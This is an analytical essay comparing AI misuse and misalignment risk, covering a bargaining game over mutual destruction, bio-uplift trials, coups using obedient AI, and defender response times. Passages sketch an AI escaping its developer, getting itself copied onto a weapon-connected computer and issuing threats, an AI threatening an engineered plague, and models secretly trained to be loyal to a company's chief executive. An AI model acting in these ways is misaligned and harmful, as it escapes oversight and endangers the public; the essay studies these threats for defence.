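### Threats that a majority cannot copy

Deterrence fails against people who are willing to destroy everything. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that a majority can copy a minority's methods of gaining influence. He lists several ways it might fail, and three of them concern destruction.

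He calls one of these human fragility. People need to stay alive, and an AI working for them has to protect them. An AI that cares about something else could gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague, and humans could not answer with the same threat. Most human misusers share this weakness, because the plague could kill them too. The exceptions are those who are prepared to die and those who have secretly vaccinated themselves and their followers.

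His points about bargaining and recklessness apply more directly to human attackers. Someone who cares less about destruction can demand concessions from someone who cares more, and take gambles the other would refuse.

A simple game, adapted from a discussion of Christiano's post, illustrates this. Two players each have a button. Whoever presses first has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If neither presses, each has an even chance of winning. The reckless player values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player differs only in valuing the other's victory at 2, because everyone survives. The cautious player moves first and can press, pass or surrender.

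If the cautious player passes, the reckless player will press, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, to the cautious player. Pressing is worth 1.8 to the cautious player and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders, even though both players have the same weapon.

Real governments have reasons to refuse that this game leaves out. Giving in once invites further threats, and they cannot be sure that the attacker will keep a promise. They can also weaken the threat. A government that could find and disable the other button in time would not have to choose between surrender and disaster, and good air filters and stockpiled masks would reduce the harm if it failed. An open threat also alerts defenders at once that someone may be planning an attack, though an attacker who simply wants everyone dead has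 no reason to make one.

### Whether one victory is enough

People who argue that obeying the law puts defenders at a disadvantage claim that an attacker can defeat the whole defence by winning in a single field, if winning there is enough for a takeover. Besides biological weapons, they mention hacking, persuasion, weapons research and long-term planning as possible fields.

The claim is hard to dispute as worded, because it assumes that winning in one field is enough. How much it matters depends on whether any such field exists. Suppose there are six, and defenders have a 95% chance of holding each. If these chances are independent, defenders hold all six about 74% of the time, so an attacker who tries all six has about a 26% chance of winning at least one. If the attacker instead has to win in three particular fields, one after another, the chance of success is about one in 8,000.

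Taking power usually looks more like the second case. In one hypothetical scenario, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. This plan requires a successful escape, a gullible accomplice, an accessible weapon and a population that obeys, and defenders could interrupt it at any of these points. A person attempting the same thing would also have to stay alive and keep control of any accomplices.

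Destruction takes fewer steps than seizing power. A group that released a sufficiently contagious and lethal virus would not have to govern anyone afterwards, so success in biology alone could be enough to cause mass death. Defences in other fields would still help, since the police might find the group through an informer or a suspicious payment before it finished the virus. The claim that an attacker needs to win in only one domain is therefore a good reason to worry about biology in particular, but a weaker reason to think that a human attacker could easily gain a decisive advantage.

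Attackers are also limited by their own AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a partly aligned AI might be enough for a single catastrophic act, but someone who wants to rule needs an AI that stays reliable for years.

### What holds attackers back

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that hacking is commonplace while chemical, biological and nuclear attacks are very rare. He attributes this to physical obstacles, which Kapoor and Narayanan also mention. But he thinks biological weapons depend most on information, since many people may be able to get the equipment. It therefore matters how much AI helps someone in an actual laboratory.

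The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

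Three tasks formed the core of the procedure: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference in actual results was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. But the models' output often included the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

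This is reassuring about the models tested, which were those of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, and the rules prohibited them from studying at home. A determined terrorist could work for a year, but would have to find the equipment and materials, which the participants received for free.

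AI helps far more with work on a computer. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet-only group.

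Laboratory robots might extend some of this advantage to physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot used to join pieces of DNA successfully. However, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the company concluded that neither model gave them material help. The trial had few participants, one of whom got very unusual results, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

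*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts sooner and experts can do more harm. This is a fair criticism, since a trained biologist already has the manual skills that the novices lacked and would know when a model had suggested the wrong sequence. But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most have careers and work with colleagues who might notice something odd.

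If an attacker needs months of laboratory work, defenders have months to act. That time helps only if someone is watching before the pathogen is released, such as a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Barak regards models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time to build such defences.

### When the defender is the attacker

If the attacker is the head of government, who normally has the authority to order a response, someone else has to order it.

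South Korea reversed a declaration of martial law within a few hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol issued it at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. Some legislators climbed over fences to get in, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted against the decree. Yoon lifted it before dawn. Parliament had the legal power to overrule him, and many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force.

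A government might depend less on soldiers and officials if AI did their work. Barak imagines AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to pursue its opponents. He also says that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to restrain a leader who uses it. If a parliament needed two and a half hours to vote, the arrests could be over by then.

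Barak thinks relying on AI trained to refuse to take part in a coup is "doomed to fail". An AI on a classified network may not know enough about the outside world to recognise a coup, and he does not want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak state secrets. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens, and use AI monitors that can read secret files and then have their memories erased. This would make abuses easier to detect, but a leader planning an abuse would have a strong reason to keep the monitors out.

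The leading AI company could pose a similar danger. In *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, compares defensive AI to police cars, which the police need because criminals have cars too. The top companies are only a few months apart. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability, leaving no competitor's AI good enough to protect anyone from the leader's. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, a government using it would in effect be run by foreign double agents.

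In that case the company would control detection as well as the attack, because it would hold the records of what its AI had done. It could also keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop executives from secretly changing this. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules. The first rule would give rivals and governments the same AI as the leader, but it would also give it to criminals unless the company could screen its customers. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but worries that a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe.

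Someone might also steal or corrupt the leader's AI. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it wanted. He also expects very few systems to matter. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best models, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Someone who corrupted one of those models would gain influence over every organisation that relied on it, including some of the defenders.

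### How response times change risk estimates

A small change in the chance of a timely response can greatly change how the risks compare. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that there is a 20% chance of one misuse attempt that would cause a catastrophe unless defenders responded in time. If they have a 95% chance of doing so, the risk from misuse is 5% of 20%, or 1%. Misuse then makes up one-seventh of the total risk, ignoring the chance that both catastrophes happen.

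| Chance of a timely response | Risk from misuse | Misuse as a share of the total, if misalignment stays at 6% | Misuse as a share of the total, if slow defenders also raise misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 4% | 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 8% | 57% | 38% |

Lowering the chance of a timely response from 95% to 80% quadruples the risk from misuse, because defenders fail 20% of the time instead of 5%. The last column accounts for slow defenders also being slow against a rogue AI. It assumes that one of the six percentage points comes from rogue AIs that defenders could stop by acting in time, and that this part grows by the same factor as the misuse risk. Misuse's share of the total risk then rises less, but the total is higher. Misalignment can therefore still be the greater danger even if defenders are slow.

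Few published risk estimates include how fast defenders are expected to respond. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The second risk is about three times the first, although misalignment is usually ranked higher. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the 8% depends on defenders being too slow.

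Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separately rates how likely each misuse scenario is and how likely it is to become an existential catastrophe if it happens. This distinction is useful because slow defenders would mainly raise the second rating. The report calls its scenarios speculative and says researchers have studied many of these risks less deeply than misalignment.

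Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters surveyed after the novice trial would expect a human-caused outbreak to become twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI. They evidently expect other obstacles to stop many of the additional people who could do the laboratory work. The forecast covers outbreaks of any size, so it doesn't estimate how many would become catastrophes.

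Some writers state the premise without quantifying it. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky hopes that aligned AIs will greatly outnumber misaligned ones but still treats stopping the dangerous ones as a separate problem. Barak thinks defenders can prevail in many settings if they have far more computing power than attackers, "assuming it is used wisely".

Barak also describes how the wrong response could turn a limited attack into a catastrophe. In his scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to cause significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and keeps new models from the public, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side attacks because it fears losing a temporary lead. Anyone who estimated the risk by counting only the terrorists' victims would class the original attack as recoverable.
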